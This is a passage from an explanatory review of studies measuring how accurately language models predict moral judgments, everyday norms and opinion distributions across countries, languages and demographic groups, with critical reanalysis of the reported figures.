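The larger Mistral model did much better than the smaller one, but the larger Llama and Qwen models did worse than their smaller versions. Llama's error grew for all 19 populations and Qwen's for 14 of them. Qwen with 7 billion parameters, one of the two smallest models, had the smallest error overall.

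The two Qwen models offer the best comparison of size because both belong to version 2.5. The Llama models are from versions 3.1 and 3.3, and the two Mistral models also differ in more than size. The Qwen results do not support the idea that larger models represent national values more accurately, although one pair is weak evidence.

Münker calls the measure a mean absolute difference, but seven of his 114 figures are above 4, the largest possible difference between two answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures may be sums or distances over several scores. They can still show which model is closer to people if he calculated them all the same way, but a difference of 1.04 does not mean about one point on the scale.

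Münker's figures don't support his conclusion that models represent Western cultures better than others. The average error across the six models is 1.57 for the European countries and 1.42 for the African ones. Without Mistral 7B, which has by far the largest errors, the averages are 1.17 and 0.90, a wider gap in Africa's favour. The larger models didn't improve more for Europe either. From the smaller to the larger Mistral, the error fell by 3.42 for Africa and 2.90 for Europe. With Qwen, it fell slightly for Africa and rose for Europe.

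### One general level for every country

Much of this may have little to do with knowledge of particular cultures. Münker observes that Mistral 7B's answers are consistently offset from people's, whatever culture the prompt names. Its answers were furthest from people's answers in Egypt and Saudi Arabia and closest in Japan and New Zealand. For Mistral's large model, the match was closest in Morocco and Egypt and furthest in Japan. Across the 19 populations, the two models' errors correlate at −0.70 (−0.55 without Japan), so each model tended to do well on the populations where the other did badly.

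This reversal would follow if, for nearly every country, the small model gave low ratings and the large one gave high ratings, and if Egyptians rated the statements higher than Japanese people did. Each population's error would then depend mainly on how far its average was from the model's usual rating. The errors of the large Mistral and the large Qwen correlate at 0.92, so the two models probably give ratings at about the same level. This explanation remains an inference because Münker's differences don't show whether a model rated too high or too low. If it is right, most of Mistral's gain from size came from a better general rating level, not from better predictions of how Egypt differs from Japan.

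It could also explain why his results differ from those of Zewail and colleagues, whose models did worst in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. A model that answers as a person may endorse nearly every virtue, which would bring it close to populations that do the same. A model that estimates an average may give more moderate ratings, which would be lower than those populations' own. The countries a model represents worst would then depend on the task as well as the model.

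The developer's home country made no obvious difference. Mistral's large model was slightly closer to Moroccans (0.34) and Egyptians (0.35) than to the French (0.40). The 19 populations include neither Americans nor Chinese, so we can't tell from them whether Llama is closer to Americans or Qwen to Chinese people. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which used the MFQ-2 and the 19 questions on ethics from the World Values Survey, reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

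### How far models separate the cultures

Münker also tested whether naming a different country changed the answers. For each model and statement, he used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the 19 simulated populations with the random variation among the 50 answers from each population. A p-value below 0.05 means that differences this large would be unusual if the country's name had no effect.

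He reports that the simulated cultures were often statistically indistinguishable, but this is mainly true of Mistral 7B. Its answers differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 statements, about as many as chance alone would produce. The count was 21 for Llama with 8 billion parameters, 32 for the large Mistral, 34 for the small Qwen and 33 for the large Qwen. For the large Llama, he could test only 23 statements and found significant differences on 21. On the other 13, the model apparently gave too few valid answers or hardly varied them.

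The larger Mistral model therefore separated countries more clearly than the smaller one, and the larger Llama model may have too, while Qwen had little room to improve. But a statistically significant difference can be very small. If a model gives almost the same answer each time, 50 repeats are enough to detect a gap of a tenth of a point between two countries, even where the real gap between their people is a full point. In the graphs for the smaller Llama and Mistral models, Llama's country profiles are much closer together than the human ones, especially on authority and loyalty.

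A model can also pass the test when its differences between countries run in the wrong direction. A model that rated Japan above Egypt on every statement would pass even if the human answers had the opposite order. Llama's larger model distinguished between countries on nearly every statement that Münker could test, but its answers were further from the human answers than the smaller model's for all 19 populations.

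## Everyday norms in 90 societies and the language of the prompt

A model can predict views on contested issues well from a country's general reputation. GPT-4's rating of how liberal each country is predicted average views on sex and family almost as well as its eight separate estimates did. Ordinary conduct is a useful check because a single ranking of countries is unlikely to fit it. People in a society who object to kissing in public may be relaxed about shouting or bargaining. People also write far less about where one may read a newspaper than about abortion.

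In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four recent models with the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated scenarios that combined one of 15 behaviours, such as eating, flirting or singing, with one of 10 situations. They used a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and each society's average for a scenario was based on a median of 54 ratings. As in the study of American norms, the models estimated the average rating of each scenario, this time for each of the 90 societies by name.

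| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, within a scenario | Spread between societies (survey = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models ranked the 150 scenarios well within a typical society but ranked the societies poorly on a typical scenario. Noise explains little of this weakness. A perfect predictor would reach about 0.90 in the second column, and correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the models' figures only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

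The last column compares the standard deviation of each model's estimates across societies with that of the survey averages. The models' estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages, or about half as much after a correction for sampling noise. Within a society, however, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so they did not avoid large differences in general.

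The poor ranking does more damage than the small spread. Let r be the correlation across societies and c the ratio in the last column. If we ignore any constant offset, the model's squared error, as a share of the error from giving every society the same estimate, is:

1 + c² − 2rc

For a scenario with GPT-5's average values, this share is 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49 ≈ 0.98, so its separate estimates for 90 societies would be only about 2% better than one estimate for all of them. If GPT-5 had made the differences between societies as large as they really are (c = 1) without ranking the societies any better, the share would be 1.46, and its separate estimates would be 46% worse than the single one.

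These results don't show whether larger models do better, because the developers have not published the four models' sizes and the models ran with different settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning.

### Kissing, talking and other behaviours

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other three models.

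The survey also asked people whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Models ranked societies more accurately on behaviours that people linked with vulgarity, even after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how much societies differ on each scenario. The researchers noticed this pattern in GPT-5, publicly registered it as a prediction, and then confirmed it in the other three models. But there were only 15 behaviours, so a few of them could account for much of the pattern.

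GPT-4's results on contested issues were similar. Its rankings of countries were excellent on homosexuality and poor on crime. One possible reason is that people write more openly about cultural differences in sexual conduct than about differences in where it is polite to talk. High scores on homosexuality or divorce therefore probably overstate how well models predict moral differences in general.

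### Western norms are easier to predict, but not because of their differences

The models ranked scenarios more accurately for Western societies than for African ones. Depending on the model, the average correlation within a society was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa. Latin America was close to the West, and Asia was between the West and Africa. The "West" here includes all of Europe as well as North America, Australia, New Zealand and Israel.

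Errors were also smaller in countries with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. But these countries tended to have more typical norms and a wider range of ratings, both of which make a society easier to predict. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these two properties, most of the association with development disappeared, and in some models all of it did. The range of ratings correlates so strongly with development (0.71) that the adjustment cannot cleanly separate the two.

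A different measure isolates what is distinctive about each society. When people in one society rated a scenario one point more acceptable than the average society did, GPT-5's estimate for that society was higher than its own average across societies by 0.25 points in the West, 0.28 in Latin America, 0.38 in Asia and 0.25 in Africa. All four models had their highest figure in Asia, although the estimates are imprecise. There is no sign that the models capture more of what sets Western societies apart. Their advantage in the West seems to come mostly from norms that are close to the general pattern.

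The models had a Western default. When the prompt named no society, three models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. These defaults were not especially close to Americans' actual survey ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies in closeness to a model's default.

The survey samples are a weakness, because about 70% of participants were students and no sample was nationally representative. To test whether this mattered, the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students in 54 societies and compared its predictions with the students' ratings. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's averages on three other values, including belief in God, also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. Samples that reflect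 national differences this well could lower the models' scores somewhat but are unlikely to explain correlations as low as 0.23.

The models also lost much of their advantage over individuals. On American norms, they were closer to the average than nearly every participant. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the local average than 82% of respondents, and the other three models were closer than 46% to 58%. Claude had the lowest correlation across societies but also the smallest average error (0.68 points, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the others), partly because it exaggerated the differences between scenarios less.

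### Prompts in the survey's language

A model may predict a society's norms badly because it lacks the knowledge or because the prompt doesn't elicit it. English prompts could contribute, since a model might have learned Turkish norms, for example, mainly from Turkish text. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the survey languages, with prompts that still named the society.

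| Model | Correlation across societies, English | Correlation, local language | Spread, English (survey = 1) | Spread, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.235 | 0.330 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.145 | 0.268 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.304 | 0.427 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Prompting in local languages slightly improved the ranking of societies and considerably increased the spread between them in two models. Some of that extra spread may come from the language of the prompt rather than from culture. For example, if a model gives lower ratings whenever the prompt is in Turkish, Turkey will look stricter than Germany whether or not it is.

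In a further test, models answered questions about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four societies' languages. Switching from English to each society's own language raised the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates from 41% to 80% of the survey's spread. But for each point of real difference between societies, its estimates differed by 0.41 points, compared with 0.40 in English, so most of the added spread did not match real differences. For GPT-5.4, the difference per point rose from 0.21 to 0.36, but with only four societies and 28 scenarios, that gain could easily be chance.

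Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner comparison because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. A model could distinguish the two only by the country's name. None of the models reproduced the differences between Algerians' and Saudis' ratings, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

These prompts name the society, so the weak results cannot be explained by a language that fails to identify it. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to draw it out. But the same wording produced fairly good rankings of societies for kissing and flirting, so the failures on talking and newspapers are more likely due to missing knowledge than to a general fault in the prompt. Translation did not remove the errors in the nine-country test by Zewail's team either.

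### When language is the only clue to the country

Other studies name no country and use the prompt's language as a proxy for one. They ask for the model's own judgment, which may simply differ from local opinion. A poor match could also mean that the model has little information about the society, or that the language did not indicate which society was meant.

In an early test of this kind, published in December 2024, Aksoy had four models answer the MFQ-2, a questionnaire on six moral concerns, 100 times in each of eight languages. Aksoy compared their answers with those of 100 people in each of six languages, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were closest overall. The models' scores were more stable and closer to people's in English than in Arabic or Japanese.

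The two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral NeMo with 12 billion, gave lower average scores on all six concerns in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese than in English, French, Spanish and Russian. Mistral NeMo's score for care, for example, was 3.13 in the first four languages and 3.97 in the other four. A drop in every concern looks more like a change in how the model uses the scale than a different set of values. Aksoy credits the larger models with a better cultural fit, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, and they also differ from the open models in developer and training data.

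The language of the prompt was also the only indication of country in the study by Vicario and colleagues that found GPT-4o-mini closest to public opinion in WEIRD countries. They took 13 questions that the World Values Survey shares with the European Values Study, asked each one ten times in each language, and weighted the answers by that language's share of the country's survey interviews. In Nigeria's score, for instance, the English answers count for 55%, the Hausa for 28%, the Yoruba for 14% and the Igbo for 3%.

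In this design, the language of a prompt may reveal little about the country. All the interviews in 12 of the countries, including Mexico and Argentina, were in Spanish, so the model's scores for them are identical on any question they share. Seven Arab countries have the same problem. English accounts for 86% of Kenya's score, and an English question about divorce contains nothing that points to Kenya rather than Canada. A poor fit in Kenya is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about Kenyans' views.

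GPT-4o-mini's answers changed with the language of the prompt, but languages that produced similar answers did not belong to the same families. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries on abortion, divorce and similar issues. That conflicts with their other findings, which put its answers close to those of WEIRD publics, who are more accepting. The study tested only one model, so it does not compare model sizes.

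### Trolley problems in 107 languages

One large study found no disadvantage for less widely spoken languages. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 Moral Machine dilemmas in English and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They gave the dilemmas to 19 models with the two options in both orders, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a moral preference.

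For each language, the researchers calculated how often a model spared larger groups, women, the young, the fit, people of high status, and humans over pets. They then measured the Euclidean distance, which can be at most √6 (about 2.45), between these six shares and the human ones in Moral Machine data from 130 countries. Only three models had an average distance below 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini was furthest from people, largely because it nearly always made the same choice where people were divided.

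For most models, the distance did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. The larger Llama 3.1 scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.38 in Chinese, and 0.58 in both Icelandic and English. It scored 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic and 0.68 in Spanish.

These distances are less impressive beside a coin flip. The worldwide weights in the original Moral Machine study imply that people spare humans over pets in about 80% of choices, larger groups and the young in 75%, people of high status in 65%, the fit in 60% and women in 55%. Random answers would give 50% for each, so their distance from people would be:

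√(0.30² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.50

By this rough standard, the best model's answers in English were no closer to people's than random answers would be. They weren't random, since they were fairly close to people's on most of the preferences and far from them mainly on gender. But a similar distance in every language may only mean that the model had the same strong preference about gender everywhere, so it doesn't show that the model has learned as much about Icelanders as about Americans.

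The number of people who speak a language is also a poor measure of how much text in that language a model has learned from. Hindi has far more speakers than German but much less text online. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that matching languages to countries is difficult, because their translations do not distinguish Mexican Spanish from the Spanish of Spain.

The language of the prompt affected the answers. The researchers sorted languages into four groups by the choices the larger Llama 3.1 model made in each language. One group included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, in which the model gave more weight to animals' lives. Another included English, Finnish and Chinese. Neither group has an obvious shared moral culture.

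In the model families tested at more than one size, size made little difference to how much the answers varied between languages. On the study's measure of this variation, Qwen 2 scored 22.2 with 7 billion parameters and 21.1 with 72 billion, while Llama 3 scored 14.9 with 8 billion and 15.3 with 70 billion. These scores are no evidence that larger models adapt more to the language of the prompt. More variation is not necessarily worse, since people in different countries also disagree.

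### Dilemmas written in each language

Translated dilemmas may carry assumptions from the original language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, addressed this with UniMoral, a dataset whose dilemmas and human verdicts both come from speakers of each language. A later version of their study covers 13 open models, some from 2026, and 194 dilemmas in each of six languages. Models chose between two actions, and the researchers compared their answers with the human majority's choices using a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Guessing gives about 0.5.

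The models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Each language had its own untranslated dilemmas, so translation errors cannot explain the gap, but the English dilemmas may have been easier.

The lowest scores probably have little to do with moral knowledge. Several models scored 0.13 in Hindi or Arabic, far below what guessing would score. A model that always picked the same option would score about that low if that option were correct 30% of the time. Farid and colleagues also give an example from another dataset in which a model's Hindi response contained no usable answer. Some of the gap is therefore likely because models failed to do the task in those languages, rather than because they lacked knowledge of local morals or because the prompt's language was a poor cue to the society.

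The study compares several sizes within three families. The table gives the scores of the smallest and largest models on the UniMoral dilemmas:

| Language | Qwen 3.5, 2 to 27 billion | Gemma 4, 2 to 26 billion | Llama 3.2 and 3.3, 3 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.52 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.35 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
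| Russian | 0.33 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.78 to 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.13 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.34 to 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.13 | 0.22 to 0.70 |

The largest Qwen model did better than the smallest in every language except Hindi, while the largest Gemma did worse in every language except Russian. Llama showed a large gain in Hindi between the smaller and the larger model in the table, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored higher than both in Hindi (0.79) and Arabic (0.90). It also did better in those two languages than in English (0.77), so even a small model need not do better in English.

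The researchers also tested the 13 models on Chinese dilemmas with verdicts from Chinese annotators. If prompting in Chinese brought out knowledge of Chinese moral views, the models should have done better in the original than in English translation. Their average score was 0.46 in Chinese and 0.52 in English. Both scores are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about which language works better, but they don't support an advantage for the local language.

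A search of one model's training text suggests why a language might be a poor guide to a community's morals. Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a mainly English model with 32 billion parameters, for phrases from its answers. About 89% of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese. The most frequent matches included essay-writing services, commentary on the video-game industry and an article about the design of a restaurant. A matching phrase doesn't show where a model learned a moral view, but much Chinese text evidently has nothing to do with what Chinese people consider right.

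## Individuals, groups and disagreement within a country

Most studies so far compare a model's answers with people's average answer, which can be a view that nobody holds. Suppose half the people in a country rate divorce 2 on the ten-point scale of the World Values Survey, and the other half rate it 9. A model that answers 5.5 matches the country's average exactly but is 3.5 points off for every person. The same answer would also match the average in a country where half the people chose 5 and half chose 6.

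A model's average error can also fall while its predictions for a minority get worse. Suppose 90% of people give divorce a rating of 9 and the other 10% give it a 2. A model that predicts the average rating, 8.3, for everyone is off by 0.7 points for the majority and 6.3 for the minority. If a newer model predicts 9 for everyone, the average error per person falls from 1.26 to 0.70 points, but the error for the minority grows to 7.

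### National averages and simulated people in 32 countries

Dillion and colleagues tested both levels on one survey, the International Social Survey Programme's questions about family life and gender roles. The main analysis used 36 questions with fixed answer options, such as a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the results.

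GPT-4.1's estimates of the national averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the survey, compared with 0.50 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. But Llama had the smaller squared error, 0.34 compared with 0.43. The published regression slopes show why. GPT-4.1's estimates varied about 1.22 times as widely as the true averages, and Llama's only 0.81 times as widely. As with GPT-5's estimates of everyday norms, 1 + c² − 2rc gives the squared error relative to that of a single estimate for every case:

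GPT-4.1: 1 + 1.22² − 2 × 0.60 × 1.22 ≈ 1.02

Llama: 1 + 0.81² − 2 × 0.50 × 0.81 ≈ 0.85

GPT-4.1 ranked the averages better, but its errors were about as large as if it had given the same number for every question in every country.

For the individual test, Llama answered as 500 real respondents per country, based on their demographic profiles. Its answers had a correlation of 0.28 with 547,419 answers from those people, and a squared error of 1.84. Giving everyone the survey's true average as the answer would have produced a smaller squared error, about 1.15. That is a demanding comparison, because Llama did not know the average.

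The countries that Llama predicted best were different in the two tasks. The table gives squared errors, with each country's rank among the 32 in brackets:

| Country | Llama, national averages | Llama, simulated people | GPT-4.1, national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.15 (1) | 2.58 (32) | 0.34 (12) |
| South Africa | 0.16 (2) | 2.12 (28) | 0.31 (6) |
| United States | 0.22 (3) | 1.70 (10) | 0.25 (1) |
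| Germany | 0.34 (15) | 1.47 (2) | 0.31 (5) |
| Iceland | 0.34 (16) | 1.38 (1) | 0.33 (10) |
| Japan | 0.64 (32) | 2.07 (27) | 0.84 (32) |

The reversal may arise partly because people disagree more in some countries, which makes errors in predicting individuals' answers larger there. Correlations are less sensitive to this disagreement. When Dillion and colleagues correlated each person's 36 answers with Llama's, India ranked in the middle at 0.27. Iceland was still first at 0.43, and South Africa was still near the bottom at 0.19.

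### Personas barely distinguish people in the same country

Even the correlation of 0.28 overstates how well Llama distinguishes between individuals, because it is pooled over questions and countries. A stricter test is whether, for one question in one country, the model predicts who agrees.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, ran this test on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, with 685 people in each of 30 countries. Most are about trust, politics, well-being and immigration, and only a few are moral questions. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) received up to 20 facts about each person.

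For Qwen, the correlation pooled over all countries and questions was 0.82. The typical correlation was 0.44 across countries on a single question and 0.03 across people within a country. A simple regression fitted to the survey reached 0.21 with five demographic facts. Such facts evidently provide little information about a person's opinions, but the models used hardly any of it.

Most of Qwen's accuracy about countries came from the country's name. With only gender, age and birth year, its typical correlation across countries was −0.03, and adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding further details did not consistently improve it. Qwen gave different answers for different people in the same country, but when Wang repeated a run, about 95% of that variation was random.

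The answer format caused some of the failures. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, Qwen ranked the countries almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.82. Most of these reversals occurred on questions where a higher number meant less agreement, and the prompt gave only the numbers without saying what they meant. In a test on 22 questions, labeling the ends of the scale in words largely removed the reversals and raised the individual-level correlation from 0.01 to 0.08. The family-values study probably avoided this problem because its prompts named every answer option.

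Again, matching a country's overall profile more closely did not mean predicting its individual people more accurately. Qwen matched Switzerland's national profile much better than Israel's (0.91 compared with 0.75), but its correlation with individuals was higher in Israel (0.08 compared with 0.01). Both models are small, so larger ones might use personal details better.

### Asking for the spread of opinion

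A model could imitate individuals poorly and still predict accurately how opinion divides. Researchers often measure the latter by repeated sampling, asking a model the same question many times and treating each answer as if it came from a different person. But models tend to repeat the same answer, so the responses are far too uniform.

Dillion and colleagues compared this method with direct questions about disagreement. In one version, the model estimated the share of people who would choose each answer. In another, it estimated the mean and standard deviation of the answers, which the researchers turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the two results.

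They measured accuracy by total variation distance, the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. If people split 70–30 and a model predicts 90–10, the distance is 0.20. These are the average distances for the 144 American scenarios:

| Model | Repeated sampling | Shares | Mean and standard deviation | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
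| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model. GPT-5 did best when it estimated shares, either alone or combined with the bell curve. GPT-3.5 and Qwen did better when they estimated a mean and standard deviation. Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 scenarios. OpenAI's newer models estimated shares more accurately than its older ones, but this trend is by release date, not model size.

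The comparison is somewhat unfair to repeated sampling, because the model was prompted there for its own judgment of each scenario. In the 32-country survey, however, the model was prompted to answer as one randomly chosen participant, and repeated sampling still failed. For worldwide opinion, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with shares. Llama's was 0.55 with repeated sampling, 0.37 with personas and 0.24 with shares.

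Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, also found that asking a model for the whole distribution of answers to American polls on political issues was more accurate and much cheaper than simulating respondents one at a time.

The bell curve can't describe the country divided between ratings of 2 and 9, a weakness that the averages in the table don't show. Even with the correct mean and standard deviation, it would put many people in the middle, where there are none. Shares can describe two opposed camps, so they are the better choice for polarized questions if the model can estimate them.

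The models' confidence ratings were more closely related to disagreement among people than to the models' own errors. Dillion and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate their confidence in their ratings of the American scenarios from 1 to 7. All three gave lower confidence ratings where people disagreed more, with correlations from −0.22 for GPT-3.5 to −0.44 for GPT-5. But GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini's confidence was slightly higher when its errors were larger (0.20). Only GPT-3.5's confidence was lower when its errors were larger (−0.21).

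GPT-5's confidence was more useful for judging its estimated shares, which were closer to the human shares when its confidence was higher. GPT-3.5's estimated shares were further from the human ones when its confidence was higher. On the family-values survey, Llama's confidence was weakly related to its accuracy about national averages, and GPT-4.1's was unrelated. A user therefore can't rely on a model's stated confidence to find its bad predictions.

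### Larger models predict distributions better

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of model size. It combines 20 datasets, including Moral Machine dilemmas, opinion surveys, personality questionnaires and risky choices. It tested 45 models, and those whose size is public range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model received a description of a group of people and predicted what share of the group would choose each answer.

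The score compares the model's total variation distance with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / equal-shares distance)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model no better than equal shares scores 0. When people split 70–30, a prediction of 90–10 scores 0, because equal shares are also off by 0.20. (The benchmark divides by the average equal-shares distance for the whole dataset, which keeps the score defined when people split evenly.)

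The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Within the four families that Hu and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models generally scored higher. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. OLMo 2 scored −21.4 with 7 billion parameters and 19.8 with 32 billion.

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points. But the gains appear to slow across the three Qwen models, from about 35 points per tenfold increase between the first two to about 11 between the last two. As in the Moral Machine studies, some of the early gain only brings small models up to the level of an uninformed guess.

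This is good evidence that size helps models predict how people's answers divide, but most of the benchmark is not about morality. Models did better on ordinary opinion questions than on Moral Machine choices. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score on the most divided questions. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people choose all options equally often. Tuning stopped helping at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with two options is a split of about 76–24.

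Their explanation is that tuning rewards a model for its single best response, which teaches it to neglect other plausible ones. A statistical breakdown supports this. It found a loss of 1.7 points from narrower predictions, alongside a gain of 6.5 points that probably came from following instructions better. However, the team read the untuned models' predictions from word probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages. Each method suits its type of model, but the difference makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to tuning.

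### Religion, politics, age and sex

Better predictions for a whole population may not extend to the groups within it. Hu and colleagues compared leading models' scores for the general population with their scores for specific groups on the same questions. These are the average changes:

| Trait that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
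| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The team chose questions on which groups differed most, so the losses would probably be smaller on a typical survey. The ranking may also partly reflect how far apart the groups are. If devout and secular people disagree more than men and women do, a model that did not use group labels would make larger errors about religion than about gender.

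Concern about religious groups goes back to an early study of 60 American demographic groups, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues' *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). When given no persona, models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Models also trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income and non-religious people. These results describe the models' default answers and don't measure how accurately the models predict other people's judgments.

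*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lacked references to religious ideas, practices and leaders. This does not by itself explain the poor predictions, because a model could be able to predict religious people's judgments and still leave religion out of its advice.

Newer tests show that naming a group in the prompt is not enough for a model to reproduce that group's views. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave models up to 15 demographic facts about real Americans, together with eight of their earlier survey answers. The surveys covered inequality, national identity and trust in institutions. The models understated the differences between groups, most of all between those defined by religious affiliation or ethnic origin. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts,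 but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. Larger models made the same errors.

Wang and colleagues also gave models a respondent's earlier answers paired with the demographics of a randomly chosen person. The predicted differences between groups mostly followed the false labels. A model can therefore reproduce a known gap between, say, Democrats and Republicans by relying mainly on the party label rather than the person's earlier answers.

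Models given demographic labels sometimes get the direction of group differences wrong. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, created 640 Korean personas and asked them eight questions about environmental and family policy. With GPT-6-sol, the personas matched the direction of real differences between demographic groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. None of the other five models matched more than half.

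The personas were also too uniform within each group. In one test with the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people who shared those traits. On one question about work and family, every persona took a position that only 61% of Koreans hold.

Adding a persona can make almost no difference. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 0.369 for agreement with men's answers without a persona and 0.366 with one. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 0.396 without a persona and 0.395 with one. Random guessing scored about 0.28. For most age groups, scores also changed by about 0.01 or less. These models are small and fairly old, but the failures of GPT-6-sol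 suggest that using a newer model does not necessarily solve the problem.

### Dilemmas that divide people

Moral dilemmas test the same ability on questions where people disagree about the right answer. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They reworded the posts and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini no longer recognized as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a model judged it acceptable when asked repeatedly.

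The gap averaged about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.22 for a panel that combined several models. It was small when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel when commenters were almost evenly split.

Some of this pattern would appear even if a model always picked the majority's verdict, because its gap would be 0.05 when 95% of people agreed and 0.45 when 55% did. The models could therefore be right about which side is more popular, even though the study shows that their repeated answers represent a divided public poorly. On the most divided dilemmas, choosing by coin flip would have produced an average gap of less than 0.1.

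The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The ten values the models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Personas based on commenters' age and gender did not help. Russo and colleagues had more success giving the model values to consider, drawn at random in proportion to how often commenters had raised them on similar topics. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. But the method used reasons from the same commenters who gave the human verdicts, so it may work less well for a population that has not already explained its views. Reddit commenters are also not representative of the general public.

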